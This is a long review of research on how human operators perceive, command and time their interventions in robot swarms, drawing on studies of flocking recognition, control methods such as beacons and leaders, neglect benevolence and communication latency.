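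There is more direct evidence that people can recognise swarming. When Craig Reynolds introduced his computer model of flocking in 1987, he noted that observers immediately saw a natural flock in it, although the motion was hard to describe in numbers. Harvey, Merrick and Abbass (2018) wrote in *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* that nobody had studied this ability systematically, and they asked people to judge the motion of a simplified version of the model. Participants' response times varied with the question they were asked about swarming, which may mean that different mechanisms in the brain handle different parts of the judgement. But an operator also has to recognise whether a swarm is searching, gathering or breaking up.

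The operator's own commands make it harder to tell what a swarm is doing. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, software steered between 10 and 100 robots for 200 seconds, then stopped for 50 seconds to test whether the new pattern would last. When the software pulled a circling group towards a distant point, the group stretched out and travelled like a flock, but in most settings it went back to circling once the pull stopped. Anyone who judged the result during the first 200 seconds would have reported a successful change. While a command is in force, the operator sees the combined effect of the command and the swarm's own rules, and needs a period without steering to separate them.

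### Span and persistence

According to Brown and colleagues, how well a person can read or influence a swarm depends on *span*, the number of robots the person observes or influences, and *persistence*, how long the observation or influence lasts. Within limits, more of one can make up for less of the other.

In a simulated swarm of 100 robots, Brown and colleagues found that they could tell a flock from a torus by looking at the paths of 20 robots over 2 time steps or 2 robots over 20 time steps, which is 40 readings either way. They judged this by eye from plots, but a simple statistical program also identified the pattern accurately, using only each sampled robot's turning rate and number of neighbours. A robot in a torus keeps turning the same way, whereas the turns of a robot in a steady flock roughly cancel out, so an observer can identify the pattern from just two robots by watching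 them long enough.

Observing fewer robots for longer works less well for finding a flock's direction. When 20 robots reported ten times a second, software needed 0.2 seconds, or 40 readings, to estimate the direction to within 5 degrees. With only 2 robots reporting, it needed 7.2 seconds, or 144 readings. Long observation is difficult partly because the flock drifts, so the older readings describe a course it has already left.

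Both results assume that the robots still form a single group. An operator who sees only two of 100 drones cannot tell that half of the other 98 have flown off, however long they watch. If the swarm may have split, the operator needs more span, because persistence cannot replace it.

Brown and colleagues compare three kinds of robot through which an operator can influence a swarm. A "predator" repels the other robots, so it affects few at a time and none for long, and it tends to break the swarm apart. A "leader" attracts the others, and those that come near stay with it. This helps to move a flock, but a leader eventually turns a torus into a flock that follows it. "Stakeholders" are ordinary members of the swarm that respond both to the operator and to their neighbours, and they can steer either pattern without destroying it. In an earlier user study that Brown and colleagues summarise,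 people performed equally well with leaders and stakeholders, but did worse and reported a higher workload with predators.

More span and persistence are therefore not always better, since too much of either can override the behaviour that makes the swarm useful. Nobody can yet use this account to calculate the right amount. Brown and colleagues describe their preliminary attempts to turn it into a formal theory as inconclusive, so designers can use it only as a guide.

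#### Four flocks at once

The paper's main new evidence is a study in which 33 people each tried to keep four flocks on course while seeing only one flock at a time. Each flock had its own target heading, which kept changing, and counted as successful if it stayed within 5 degrees of the target for at least half of the session.

To predict how many flocks a person could manage, Brown and colleagues added observation time (OT) to the usual fan-out formula:

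fan-out = NT / (IT + OT) + 1

An operator who returns to a flock after a period of neglect has to find out where it is going before correcting it. In the easy condition, the operator could see 20 robots and steer 70, and a visit was expected to take about 5.5 seconds. In the hard condition, the operator could see 2 and steer 40, and the expected time rose to about 18.5 seconds. Observation accounted for 7 of the 13 extra seconds. With a neglect time of 19.25 seconds, the fan-out, or number of flocks one operator can manage, falls from 19.25/5.5 + 1 = 4.5 to 19.25/18.5 + 1, or about 2.

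| Robots seen and steered | Changes in target heading | Predicted flocks | Flocks kept on course | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 70 | Small | 4 | 2.93 | 220 |
| 20 and 70 | Large | 2 | 1.72 | 254 |
| 2 and 40 | Small | 2 | 1.48 | 286 |
| 2 and 40 | Large | 1 | 0.51 | 324 |

The predictions were too high every time, although they put the conditions in roughly the right order. In the two middle rows, the number of flocks people kept on course did not differ significantly, but people reported a significantly higher workload when they could see and steer fewer robots. An operator with a poor view may therefore perform normally while working harder, and a supervisor who looked only at the results would miss this.

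In a pilot for the study, participants took a long time to judge a flock's direction precisely enough by eye, so the researchers had software calculate it and draw it as a line, with dashed lines on either side for the uncertainty. Because participants had this help when they managed flocks as units, the study does not establish that people perceive collective state directly. The number of robots participants could see also changed along with the number they could steer, so the results do not show how much of the extra workload came from the poorer view.

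### When a summary is enough

Operators did very well with a summary in the best-known experiment on the subject, although the example of the four robots suggests that summaries are dangerous. *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, a 2012 paper by Nunnally and colleagues, compared three levels of communication between a swarm and its operator. Participants performed poorly at the lowest level but well at the medium level, which sent only a summary, and at the highest level, which sent every robot's position. Kolling and colleagues report that the difference between the medium and high levels was not statistically significant.

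The companion paper by Nunnally and colleagues describes the set-up. Twenty-five participants each guided 30 simulated robots through an open area for ten minutes at each level, in random order. The area had six regions, each with one coloured target, and participants had to match the targets to the regions. They had a paper map of the regions, but the screen did not show the boundaries. They could send the robots towards a point or stop them.

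At the low level, one robot at a time reported its state and then passed the turn to a random neighbour. The screen kept the last 21 reports, in which some robots could appear several times and others not at all. Participants often had to wait for several reports before they could tell whether the robots were moving in the same direction. They gave fewer commands than at the other levels, and the robots' communication network was less well connected.

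At the medium level, the swarm calculated its own summary. The screen showed the group's average position, an ellipse for its shape and density, and a number for how much the headings varied. It also showed the percentage of robots that could sense a target of each colour. Up to four robots could send updates every half second, so that smaller groups that had broken away could still appear. This is considerably more than the centre and average heading that Kolling and colleagues describe for the medium level. At the high level, the screen showed every robot's position and heading every half second.

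The summary worked because it contained the information this task required. The robots had only one behaviour, which was to agree on a direction and move, so the operator needed to know where they were, whether they had agreed, whether any had broken away and what they had found. The two groups in the table of four robots would have looked identical on this display, but operators did not need to distinguish circling from disorder because a swarm with that single behaviour has no reason to circle. The result supports using summaries to move a group and search with it when designers know in advance which facts will matter. It does not show that summaries would work for swarms that can settle into several patterns, or that they would reveal unexpected faults that none of the chosen numbers reflect. With 25 participants, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the summary was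 as good as the full picture.

The swarm was better connected in trials with more commands, even though the researchers had warned participants that every new command might break the group's connections. Participants who gave many commands tended to choose points close to the middle of the swarm, which drew the robots together. Some of them had apparently learned to use the side effects of their commands. The experiment did not assign anyone to a strategy, so the link between more commands and better connections is a correlation.

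### Learning to predict a swarm

To choose an order, the operator has to recognise what the swarm is doing now and foresee how it will respond. Tabibian, Lewis and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Cognitively-based Analytic Model of Human Control of Swarms*, studied whether people can learn to predict the response from experience. According to Kolling and colleagues, the average share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80% over 50 trials, where guessing would have produced 50%.

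In *Abstraction of analytical models from cognitive models of human control* (Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues, 2015), 48 people recruited online saw the starting positions of 20 simulated robots and some obstacles. They could tell the whole swarm either to "Rendezvous", which brought the robots together, or to "Deploy", which spread them out. The aim was to cover as much of the area as possible, and the robots left trails showing where they had been.

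The names made the right choice seem more obvious than it was. Spreading out was usually better if the robots started close together. If they started far apart, they usually covered more ground by coming together, because they swept the area between them. A person who associates gathering with the end of a search would choose wrongly in those cases.

In ten training trials, participants tried both behaviours and saw the result of each. In the 50 trials that followed, they saw only the result of the behaviour they had chosen. Most of their mistakes occurred when the two results were close, so many of these errors made little difference to the outcome.

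The improvement may overstate how much people learned about swarms in general. Every second trial in the last twenty was a slightly altered copy of a training trial, so participants could have remembered some of the answers. Everyone also saw nearly the same situations in the same order, so if the later ones happened to be easier, the average would have risen even without learning.

People can also choose well without understanding the robots. Sycara and colleagues built a computer model of the participants' memory. For each past case, it stored how far off-centre the robots had started, how widely they were spread and how much area each behaviour had covered. For a new case, it used similar stored cases to estimate how much area each of the two behaviours would cover, then chose the better one. The model contained no information about the robots' rules, yet it closely matched most of the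 human choices. Someone who learns this way would probably need new examples if the robots' sensors, speed or surroundings changed.

The experiment tested a narrow kind of prediction. Participants saw every starting position accurately, chose once between two behaviours and received a score. They never had to recognise a behaviour already under way, notice that it had gone wrong or decide when to intervene.

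### Human, swarm and interface as one system

Sycara and colleagues wanted a mathematical model of the operator that engineers could combine with a model of the swarm to check the safety of the two together. Vinod, Tang and colleagues pursue the same idea in *Validation of Cognitive Models for Collaborative Hybrid Systems with Discrete Human Input*. They represent the operator as a controller that chooses each action with a certain probability in each situation, then calculate which states the system may reach. This treats misreadings as part of the system's normal behavior, so a swarm that is safe only if its operator always chooses correctly would fail the check.

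Hasbach and Bennewitz (2020), in *A Neuro-inspired Theory of Joint Human-Swarm Interaction*, propose treating the human, the swarm and the interface as one system from the start of the design, which they call a joint human-swarm loop. This system should adapt to surprises, keep working after losing robots, and keep working as groups join or separate. The person provides most of the adaptability, and the robots' decentralised organisation provides the other two properties.

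Hasbach and Bennewitz model this loop on the nervous system. When people walk, networks of nerve cells called central pattern generators produce the rhythm of their steps. The brain can speed up or change the rhythm, and signals from the senses adjust it, but the person does not plan each muscle movement. Hasbach and Bennewitz suggest that a swarm could similarly act as an extension of its operator's body, and call the result a "swarm-amplified human". The operator would then attend to the surroundings through the swarm, much as people feel the ground through a walking stick, and would no longer have to decode the swarm itself.

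They make four predictions about what would help:

- People should be able to influence the swarm partly without deliberate commands, as long as they can understand the effect.
- Signals should travel through a flexible network of robots, with as little data as possible.
- The operator should get an overall picture from robots nearby, which combine and pass on what more distant robots have sensed.
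- Sights, sounds and touch from the swarm should match in time and place, as sensations from a part of the body do.

One of their examples is a firefighter who works among the robots. Sensors measure the firefighter's alertness, and the swarm receives this as a signal. When alertness is high and a robot detects strong heat, that part of the swarm switches to a retreat without the firefighter having to give an order.

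This might narrow the representation gap, but it could also create a new one. Suppose a falling beam startles the firefighter while some robots are searching a hot room. Both conditions hold, so the robots may leave although nobody wanted them to. The firefighter then has to work out that the robots were reacting to the firefighter's own body, not to something they had found. People also have a lifetime of practice with their limbs and get almost immediate feedback from them, while a swarm on a slow radio link cannot give feedback that quickly.

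Hasbach and Bennewitz presented their predictions as a starting point and left the experiments to later work. Hasbach, who now publishes as Rockbach, developed the proposal further with Bennewitz in *The Design of Self-Organizing Human-Swarm Intelligence* (2021). They argue for a balance between central and decentralised control, and support one part of the design with a computational experiment in which the swarm itself serves as the interface, using very simple rules. Such an experiment can show that the mechanism works in principle, but to find out whether operators understand such a swarm better, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary display and measure how often people recognise a split, a stalled decision or a change of pattern.

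## How an operator gives a swarm orders

Suppose 64 drones are searching a district damaged by an earthquake. The operator learns that people may be trapped near a school in the north-east and wants more drones there while the rest carry on. The swarm cannot receive that order as a whole, so the operator has to change something about the individual drones or what they sense. The search pattern changes as the drones react.

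In their survey, Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways to give a swarm orders. The operator can choose a behaviour for the robots, change the parameters in their rules, change their surroundings, or steer a few of them as leaders. An operator who types or speaks a request to a language model still needs one of these methods to get the order to the robots.

| Method | What the operator enters for the school | How the order spreads | Communication needed | Typical failure |
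|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour | A group of drones, the behaviour "come" and the school's position | Each selected drone switches to other rules | A short message, and recent positions for selecting drones | No available behaviour fits the task |
| Changing parameters | A larger share of departures towards the north-east | Each drone applies the new value, and the pattern shifts as they interact | A short message to every drone | The group's response is hard to predict |
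| Altering the surroundings | An attracting beacon at the school | Drones respond when they come within range | A local signal or a shared virtual map | The beacon is too strong, too weak or left in place too long |
| Steering leaders | Steering commands for one or a few drones | Neighbours follow the leaders, and others follow the neighbours | A fast link to the leaders and contact between neighbours | The leader fails or loses its followers |

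### Choosing a behaviour from a playbook

A playbook is a library of pre-programmed swarm behaviours that an operator can choose from. In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues gave operators of simulated robots seven behaviours. The robots could stop, move towards a point, move away from one, head in the same direction, wander at random, gather at a place they agreed on, or spread out.

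The order travels as a short message, and each robot that receives it switches to the program for the behaviour ordered. To spread out, a robot works out which points on the map are nearer to it than to any other robot, moves towards the centre of that area, and repeats this as its neighbours move. On open ground, this gives the group good coverage without anyone assigning positions. The mathematical guarantee of good coverage does not hold when there are obstacles, and a damaged district has many.

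The operator could draw a box around 16 drones, send them to the school and then tell them to spread out. Radio range may limit these movements. In the simulation, the software blocked any movement that would break a required network link. If the drones' radios reach 80 metres and the school is 600 metres from the base station, the chain needs eight links, so at least seven drones have to stay between the base station and the one at the school.

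This method needs little communication over the network because the robots work by themselves between commands. But the designers have to foresee what the operator will want. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, consider playbooks intuitive because the operator can ignore the swarm's inner workings and think about the mission. However, the operator cannot influence low-level behaviour. If the playbook offers "search evenly" and "gather at a point", an operator who wants the whole district searched, but the streets around the school searched twice as thoroughly, has to improvise by splitting the swarm.

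A ready-made behaviour also contains its designers' assumptions about the surroundings. Crandall and colleagues simulated 100 robots that chose a new base the way honey bees choose a nest. Robots that found a site returned to the hub to advertise it, and they advertised better sites for longer. Other robots then inspected the advertised sites, and once enough robots had gathered at one site, the swarm began to move there.

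They ran this behaviour 30 times in each of ten environments. In eight of them, most of the robots ended up at the best site, with averages from 58% to 99.5%. In the other two, about 70% chose a worse site near the hub, and fewer than 9% reached the best one, which lay farther away near traps and obstacles. An operator who ordered "find the best base" there would have chosen the right behaviour, but most of the robots would still have chosen a worse site. The swarm also can't correct an operator who chooses the wrong behaviour, because it has no model of the mission with which to detect the mistake.

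### Changing parameters

Parameters are the numbers in the robots' rules, such as the distance they keep from their neighbours. The operator sends a new value, each robot stores it, and the group rearranges itself as the robots apply it.

Suppose the 64 drones hover in an eight-by-eight grid, 50 metres apart. Each watches a patch of 50 by 50 metres, so together they cover 400 by 400 metres. Doubling the spacing to 100 metres quadruples the area to 800 by 800 metres, though each drone then has four times as much ground to watch. But if their radios reach only 80 metres, the drones can no longer receive their neighbours' signals, and the rules that hold the grid together stop working. If the order to spread out reaches only some of the drones, those that miss it try to stay at 50 metres while their neighbours back away to 100.

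Even when every robot applies the new value correctly, the group may switch abruptly to another pattern, as shoals did in simulations by Couzin and colleagues.

Most parameters do not refer to a place, so the operator cannot use them to send the swarm to the school. Crandall and colleagues planned a partial solution for robots that set out from a central hub. A round display shows the directions in which the robots leave, and the operator drags its edge to send more or fewer of them each way. In the damaged district, the operator could use this to make drones leaving with fresh batteries head north-east more often. The setting expires after a while, which limits the effect of a mistake.

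Adjusting parameters can help when the operator sees very little. If robots keep recruiting one another to poor sites, the operator can shorten the time they spend advertising a site, which forces them to keep searching. The operator needs to understand how the parameters affect one another, though not where a better site is. Crandall and colleagues therefore doubt that the method always suits novices.

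When Kolling and colleagues wrote their survey, there was almost no evidence from human operators. Engineers usually set parameters while designing a swarm and then leave them alone. One system in the survey let the operator specify properties of the whole group, such as its radius, and a learning algorithm looked for settings for the individual robots that would produce them. Its developers tried it with six simulated and six real robots but reported no tests with human subjects.

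### Altering the surroundings

The operator can also change what the robots react to, leaving their rules as they are. The change can be physical, such as opening or closing a gate, but it is usually virtual and exists only for the robots. A virtual beacon has a position, a range and a behaviour. Every robot within range adopts that behaviour, and a robot within range of several beacons follows the nearest one. Virtual pheromones work like ants' scent trails and fade with time. The survey by Kolling and colleagues mentions a simulation in which operators used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots.

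In *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) explain that when an operator selects a group of robots, the selection stays with those robots wherever they go, while a beacon stays in one place and affects any robot that comes near it. If gas is leaking in one street of the damaged district, a repelling beacon keeps away every drone that approaches, even an hour later. With selection, the operator would have to select each drone before it entered the street. Selection is more convenient for the team going to the school, because the operator can redirect the same drones without looking for them again.

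The two methods also need different information. The operator has to know where drones are to select them. A beacon transmitter at the school can broadcast to nearby drones even if the operator doesn't know their positions. If the beacon is only a point on a virtual map, each drone needs an estimate of its own position, and one with a large error will respond in the wrong street.

The hard part is choosing the beacon's strength. Crandall and colleagues describe an operator who tries to move a swarm's base out of a threatened area by placing an attracting beacon on the safe side. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and choose a poor site nearby. If it is too weak, they may choose an excellent site that is still under threat. At the school, too strong a beacon would crowd the drones over the building and leave the surrounding streets unsearched.

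Their preliminary design limits the effect of an operator's mistakes. Beacons expire, robots sometimes ignore them, and the operator has to wait before placing another. A distracted operator therefore cannot leave the swarm stuck in one place. But an operator who was right about the school has to keep renewing the beacon, and some drones will still ignore it. Crandall and colleagues expect that in any swarm modelled on bees or ants, giving the operator more influence will make the swarm less able to tolerate the operator's errors. They sketched several possible forms of this trade-off but did not measure any.

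### Selection and beacons compared

Because a beacon and a selection can trigger the same behaviours, researchers can compare the two methods directly. Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis first reported such an experiment in 2012, and Kolling and colleagues analysed it further in 2013. The 32 participants, mostly students, controlled simulated robots with one method or the other. After 25 minutes of training, each completed seven five-minute missions. The five maps ranged from open ground to an unknown area with walls and clutter.

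The task resembled a search for people. Figures appeared at random places, each holding some information, and robots had to come close to collect it. Any figure without a robot nearby steadily lost information. The operator could see a robot or give it orders only when an unbroken chain of radio links reached it.

| Average per mission, 100 robots | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
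| Instructions given | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected per instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by individual robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Participants with beacons gave fewer instructions but caused more than twice as many changes of behaviour. Many of these changes apparently did harm, since participants whose beacons affected more robots at a time tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.45), while selection showed no such link. Kolling and colleagues suggest that novices did worse with beacons because mistakes last longer. A badly placed beacon keeps affecting robots that were searching usefully until the operator notices and removes it.

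They also suspect that beacons mainly require more training. Two experienced operators who had helped design the system scored higher with selection than with beacons in six of the seven missions, often by a wide margin. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but their results give no sign that experience closes the gap.

The experiment provides less clear evidence about which method suits larger swarms. On two of the maps, participants controlled 50, 100, 150 or 200 robots, and the researchers made individual robots weaker as the number grew so that the swarms had similar overall capability. With 50 robots, the fitted scores were almost equal, at about 693 for selection and 686 for beacons. With 200, they fell to about 571 and 466. The researchers concluded in their 2013 paper that selection scales better. But when they analysed these missions together with those of an autonomous swarm,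 they found no significant interaction between control method and swarm size, so it is uncertain whether scores fall faster with beacons as swarms grow.

The 2012 paper had used the same data to suggest that beacons had potential in larger swarms. With selection, more instructions went with higher scores, most strongly with 200 robots (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.11 for 50). With beacons, the correlation was weak at every swarm size. Beacons would save effort as swarms grow if a few well-placed ones could replace many selections, but the participants did not manage to use them that way.

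Simple software outscored both groups on open ground. Robots that wandered at random and approached any figure they detected averaged 847 over all the maps. On the maps with obstacles, they scored 695, compared with 719 for people using selection and 590 for people using beacons. More advanced programs, in which the robots repelled one another and moved towards figures, beat the human averages on every map.

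The comparison favours the software, because the researchers wrote it for this exact task and gave people only general-purpose behaviours. To copy the simple program with beacons, an operator would have had to place, switch and remove a beacon for each of about 75 figures, or about 225 actions in five minutes. The software also recognised every figure, whereas a rescuer often has to decide whether a blurred shape is a person. The result supports automating routine searching and leaving the operator to make decisions such as whether the telephone call about the school should change the search.

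### Steering leader robots

With leader control, the operator steers one or a few robots and relies on the others to follow. The input can be continuous, as with a joystick, or an occasional new destination. In Brown and colleagues' terms, a single leader gives the operator little span, which the operator has to make up for with persistence.

The survey by Kolling and colleagues distinguishes two ways for the leader's influence to spread. In explicit leadership, nearby robots recognise the leader and copy its heading. In tacit leadership, the leader looks like any other robot, and its neighbours include its heading in their average. Suppose a drone and three of its neighbours are heading east when a fourth neighbour, the leader, turns 90 degrees to the north. Under explicit leadership, the drone also turns the full 90 degrees. Under tacit leadership, if it adopts the average of the five headings,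 it turns only 90/5 = 18 degrees at first, and more later if the leader keeps its course.

Averaging also reduces the effect of errors. If the follower misjudges the leader's heading by 40 degrees, its own heading is off by 40 degrees under explicit leadership but only 8 under tacit leadership. This fits the experiments in the survey, where explicit leadership gave operators better control overall but tacit leadership worked better when sensing errors were large.

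To send drones to the school, the operator would fly a leader there and check that others were following. The link to the leader has to be fast, because the operator steers using the information it sends back. The other drones only need to stay in contact with their neighbours. If the leader flies too far ahead or disappears behind a tall building, it may arrive alone.

Leader control seems to take little extra effort as a swarm grows, since steering one robot is the same work whether 50 or 500 follow. In one study in the survey, which used simulated and real robots, leader control scaled reasonably well in a foraging task, with operator effort close to constant, or O(1), as the swarm grew. That task had no obstacles to interrupt the chain of followers.

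Another difficulty is that a leader's influence takes longer to reach distant drones. If each of the 64 drones in the grid reacts only to those directly beside, in front of or behind it, the influence of a leader in one corner takes 14 steps to reach the opposite corner. In a grid of 256 drones, it takes 30. During that time, some drones are following the new order and others the old one.

Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, expect steering leaders to become cumbersome as swarms grow, and they tested a way of influencing every robot at once. Their drones followed the rules of the model by Couzin and colleagues, with one addition:

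d′ = d + αu

Here d is the direction a drone would choose by itself, u is the operator's input and α sets how much the input counts. If α is 0, the drones ignore the operator. Suppose d points east, u points north and both have length 1. With α = 0.5 the drone turns about 27 degrees towards the north, and with α = 5 it turns about 79 degrees. By changing α, the operator can adjust how much of the swarm's own behaviour to override.

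In the test, one person wearing a virtual-reality headset guided 16 simulated drones with two hand-held controllers. Software turned the position and movement of the controllers into a separate input for each drone. The swarm could not get through a narrow canyon by itself but got through with the person's help. Because the test used only 16 drones, it does not show that the method works better than leaders in large swarms. The operator also has to keep guiding for as long as the swarm needs help. The formula applies the same α to every drone, so it does not single out a team for the school, though Barclay and Jerath mention that designers could give drones different values.

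### Orders that still apply when robots are lost

Some orders work differently when the swarm changes size. "Send 16 drones to the school" uses a quarter of a swarm of 64. If half the drones have landed with empty batteries, the same order uses half of those that remain. An order to follow a leader may stop working if that drone crashes, although an algorithm in the survey can choose new leaders as the communication network changes.

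A scale-invariant command does not depend on the number of robots. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022) developed one in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* by extending their project's earlier tablet system for marking search regions. The operator draws on a map, using blue for places to search and green for places to avoid. Software turns the drawing into a distribution that gives each part of the map a share of the search, and sends that distribution to every robot.

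Each robot then plans its own path by a method called ergodic coverage. The robots exchange estimates of where the swarm has already spent its time, and each favours places that have had less than their share. Over a long enough search, the result should approach

time spent in region R by all robots / total time of all robots = φ(R),

where φ(R) is the share that the drawing gives to region R.

Suppose the operator's drawing assigns half of the search to the streets around the school. In one hour, 64 drones provide 64 drone-hours, and 32 of those go to the streets around the school. If only 32 drones are left, they spend 16 drone-hours there, which is still half. The drones are still following the order, but they search the area only half as thoroughly, and the operator has to judge whether that is enough.

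Other systems divide the map into patches and assign each robot its own. When a robot fails, its patch goes unsearched until the software redraws the boundaries. With ergodic coverage, no robot has a fixed patch, so when one fails, the others use their shared estimates to find areas that need more coverage and move there. New robots need only the current drawing and the estimates to join. The order stays in force until the operator changes it, so the operator can do other work.

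Meyer and colleagues demonstrated the system in a simulator with up to 50 robots and in the field with a smaller team of ground vehicles, as part of DARPA's OFFSET programme. They report that performance declined gradually as robots dropped out and that operators could redraw the map during a mission.

The drawing avoids some of the limits of a playbook because the operator can mark areas that no designer had thought of. But a map of search shares can only describe where to search. It cannot express an order such as "Two drones must watch the school gate from opposite sides", which specifies the drones' positions relative to each other. The result also depends on the operator's guess about where survivors are. If the telephone call named the wrong school, the swarm will concentrate its search on the wrong streets and keep doing so even as it loses drones.

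## Timing, delay and lost communication

A correct order can still go wrong if the operator gives it at a bad moment, or if it reaches the robots late or only some of them. The fan-out formula assumes that robots do worse the longer the operator neglects them. Swarms with neglect benevolence can instead do better if the operator waits, because their robots need time after each order to agree on a heading or settle into new positions, and another order during that time can undo their progress.

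### When waiting is faster

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. Suppose a swarm is on its way to one goal when the mission changes and the operator wants it at another. Let s be the time the operator waits before giving the new order, x(s) the state of the swarm at that moment, and D(x) the time the swarm then needs to reach the new goal from state x. If the aim is to arrive as early as possible, what matters is the total time

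T(s) = s + D(x(s)).

Neglect benevolence occurs when a swarm reaches its goal sooner if the operator waits before giving an order. If the operator waits s seconds and the swarm then takes D seconds to reach the goal, the total time is T(s) = s + D. In these terms, the condition is that T(s) < T(0) for some s greater than 0. Waiting another second reduces the total time only if it shortens D by more than a second.

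A simple example shows how this can happen. The centre of a swarm moves along a line at a speed, in units per second, equal to 0.1 times its distance from its current goal. It starts at 10 and is heading for −10, but the operator now wants it within 0.1 of 0. If the order arrives when the centre is at x, the swarm needs another 10 × ln(|x| / 0.1) seconds to get there.

| Order given after | Position at that moment | Time still needed | Total time |
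|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 46 s | 46 s |
| 5 s | 2.1 | 31 s | 36 s |
| 7 s | about 0 | about 0 s | about 7 s |
| 10 s | −2.6 | 33 s | 43 s |
| 20 s | −7.3 | 43 s | 63 s |

If the operator gives the new order immediately, the swarm slows down as it approaches the new goal at 0 and takes 46 seconds to get there. If the operator leaves the old order in force, the swarm is still 10 units from its old goal when it passes 0, so it crosses at 1 unit per second and the operator only has to give the new order at that moment. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the swarm overshoots and must come back. Any delay of up to about 11 seconds is better than none, but most of the gain depends on giving the order very close to the crossing, since an order two seconds before it still leads to a total of 36 seconds. Waiting helps only for some goals. If the new goal were at 20, every second of delay would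 carry the swarm further from it.

The model treats the swarm as a single point that can stop or turn instantly. It leaves out errors, radio delay and individual robots that could scatter or lose one another. On a line, the swarm also has to pass through the new goal on its way to the old one. Fifty robots changing formation have a hundred coordinates in total and will usually come near the new formation without passing exactly through it, so the saving is likely to be smaller and the best moment harder to identify.

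Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to give an order. Sycara's *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016) describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. Their rules stay the same over time, their response is proportional to their state and input, and they settle down if left alone. The proof shows that each has some states in which an immediate order is a mistake, but not that waiting is usually right.

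In one of Sycara's examples with several robots, an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal region, whereas all of them reached it after a delayed order. In another, the robots had to change formation, and the best time to give the order was after 20.6 seconds, so 10 seconds was too early. Some deadlines can be met only by waiting. In the one-dimensional example, an operator who had to bring the swarm to 0 within 30 seconds would fail if they gave the order immediately.

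### Learning when to act

Operators rarely have equations for calculating when to send a command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, studied whether people can learn good timing by watching. Simulated robots moved from random positions into a first formation, and participants chose when to send them to a second, aiming for the earliest possible arrival. During the experiment, participants learned to approximate the best moment.

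Li, Nam and colleagues report in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that participants in timing tasks almost always acted before the best moment. This fits the general advice to attend to machines promptly, which most people already have in mind when they start.

*Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) compared a display that showed only the robots' positions with one that added their velocities and headings, and the fuller display seemed to help. Sycara offers a reason why positions alone are hard to read. People recognise a group by its common motion, as when birds fly the same way, but robots changing formation move in many directions at once. A plain map doesn't show when they pass closest to the shape the operator wants.

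People may also learn to wait without seeing the whole swarm. In a 2016 experiment described by Kolling and colleagues, one group of operators saw the whole swarm in only the first of three trials, and another never saw it. When operators couldn't see the whole swarm, they could request the robots' local sensor readings. The researchers found evidence of neglect benevolence among trained and expert operators, and seeing the whole swarm in the first trial did not speed up learning.

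If software can calculate the best moment for an order, it could also tell the operator when to give it, or hold the order until then. Nagavalli and colleagues suggested such automated aids in 2014. These aids require knowledge of the swarm's current state and how it will respond, and operators have to be willing to use them.

Li and colleagues encountered that last difficulty when they tested a related aid. Their 21 participants planned routes for ten simulated robots around obstacles by listing behaviours, such as flocking north or gathering, and how long each should last. Ten participants had to enter both the behaviours and the durations themselves. The other eleven had the option of entering only the durations and letting software find the best behaviours to fit them. The groups did not differ significantly in the length of the robots' paths or in the time they took, and both completed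 about three quarters of the maps.

People who had the aid used it for only a quarter of their sequences. It took up to eight seconds to produce a result, and if the durations were too short for the robots to reach the goal, it could leave them close to the goal but on the wrong side of an obstacle. Frequent users found shorter paths than everyone else, but they had chosen to use the aid often, so they may have been better planners to begin with. The human also still had to choose the durations, and therefore the timing.

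### Ten seconds each way

Latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, makes good timing harder because the operator sees outdated information and the order takes effect later. Suppose each signal in the one-dimensional example takes ten seconds. The swarm passes 0 after 7 seconds, the operator sees it there after 17, and the order arrives after 27, when the swarm is already close to −10. The task then takes about 72 seconds in total, compared with 43 if the operator sends the order blindly at the start.

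In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested how such a delay affected 21 people. Each person guided 40 simulated wheeled robots around an open 100-by-100-metre area to look for 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Participants had a worksheet showing which of six regions held many targets and which held few.

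Operators could stop the robots or give them a heading. Each robot misjudged the ordered heading by a random error, then corrected it by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. Another command applied "constraints", which pushed apart robots closer than 1.5 metres and pulled together those more than 3 metres apart. The researchers left this command to the operator because robots moving into position would have disturbed the averaging.

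Each operator completed one mission without delay, one with ten seconds of delay in each direction, and one with the same delay and a predictive display. In the delayed missions, 20 seconds passed before the operator saw any response to an order. The predictive display drew a pale shadow where each robot would be 20 seconds later if it kept its reported heading and speed. For a robot moving at half a metre per second, the shadow was ten metres ahead. After the operator sent an order, the shadows went no further than the point at which the order would take effect.

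| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of target-rich regions (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found and the coverage. With the predictive display, neither differed significantly from the missions without delay, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the impediment. On average, however, the display recovered only about two thirds of the loss in targets and half of the loss in coverage. With 21 participants, the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. Walker and colleagues also compare the predictive display only with the missions without delay, not directly with the plain delayed display.

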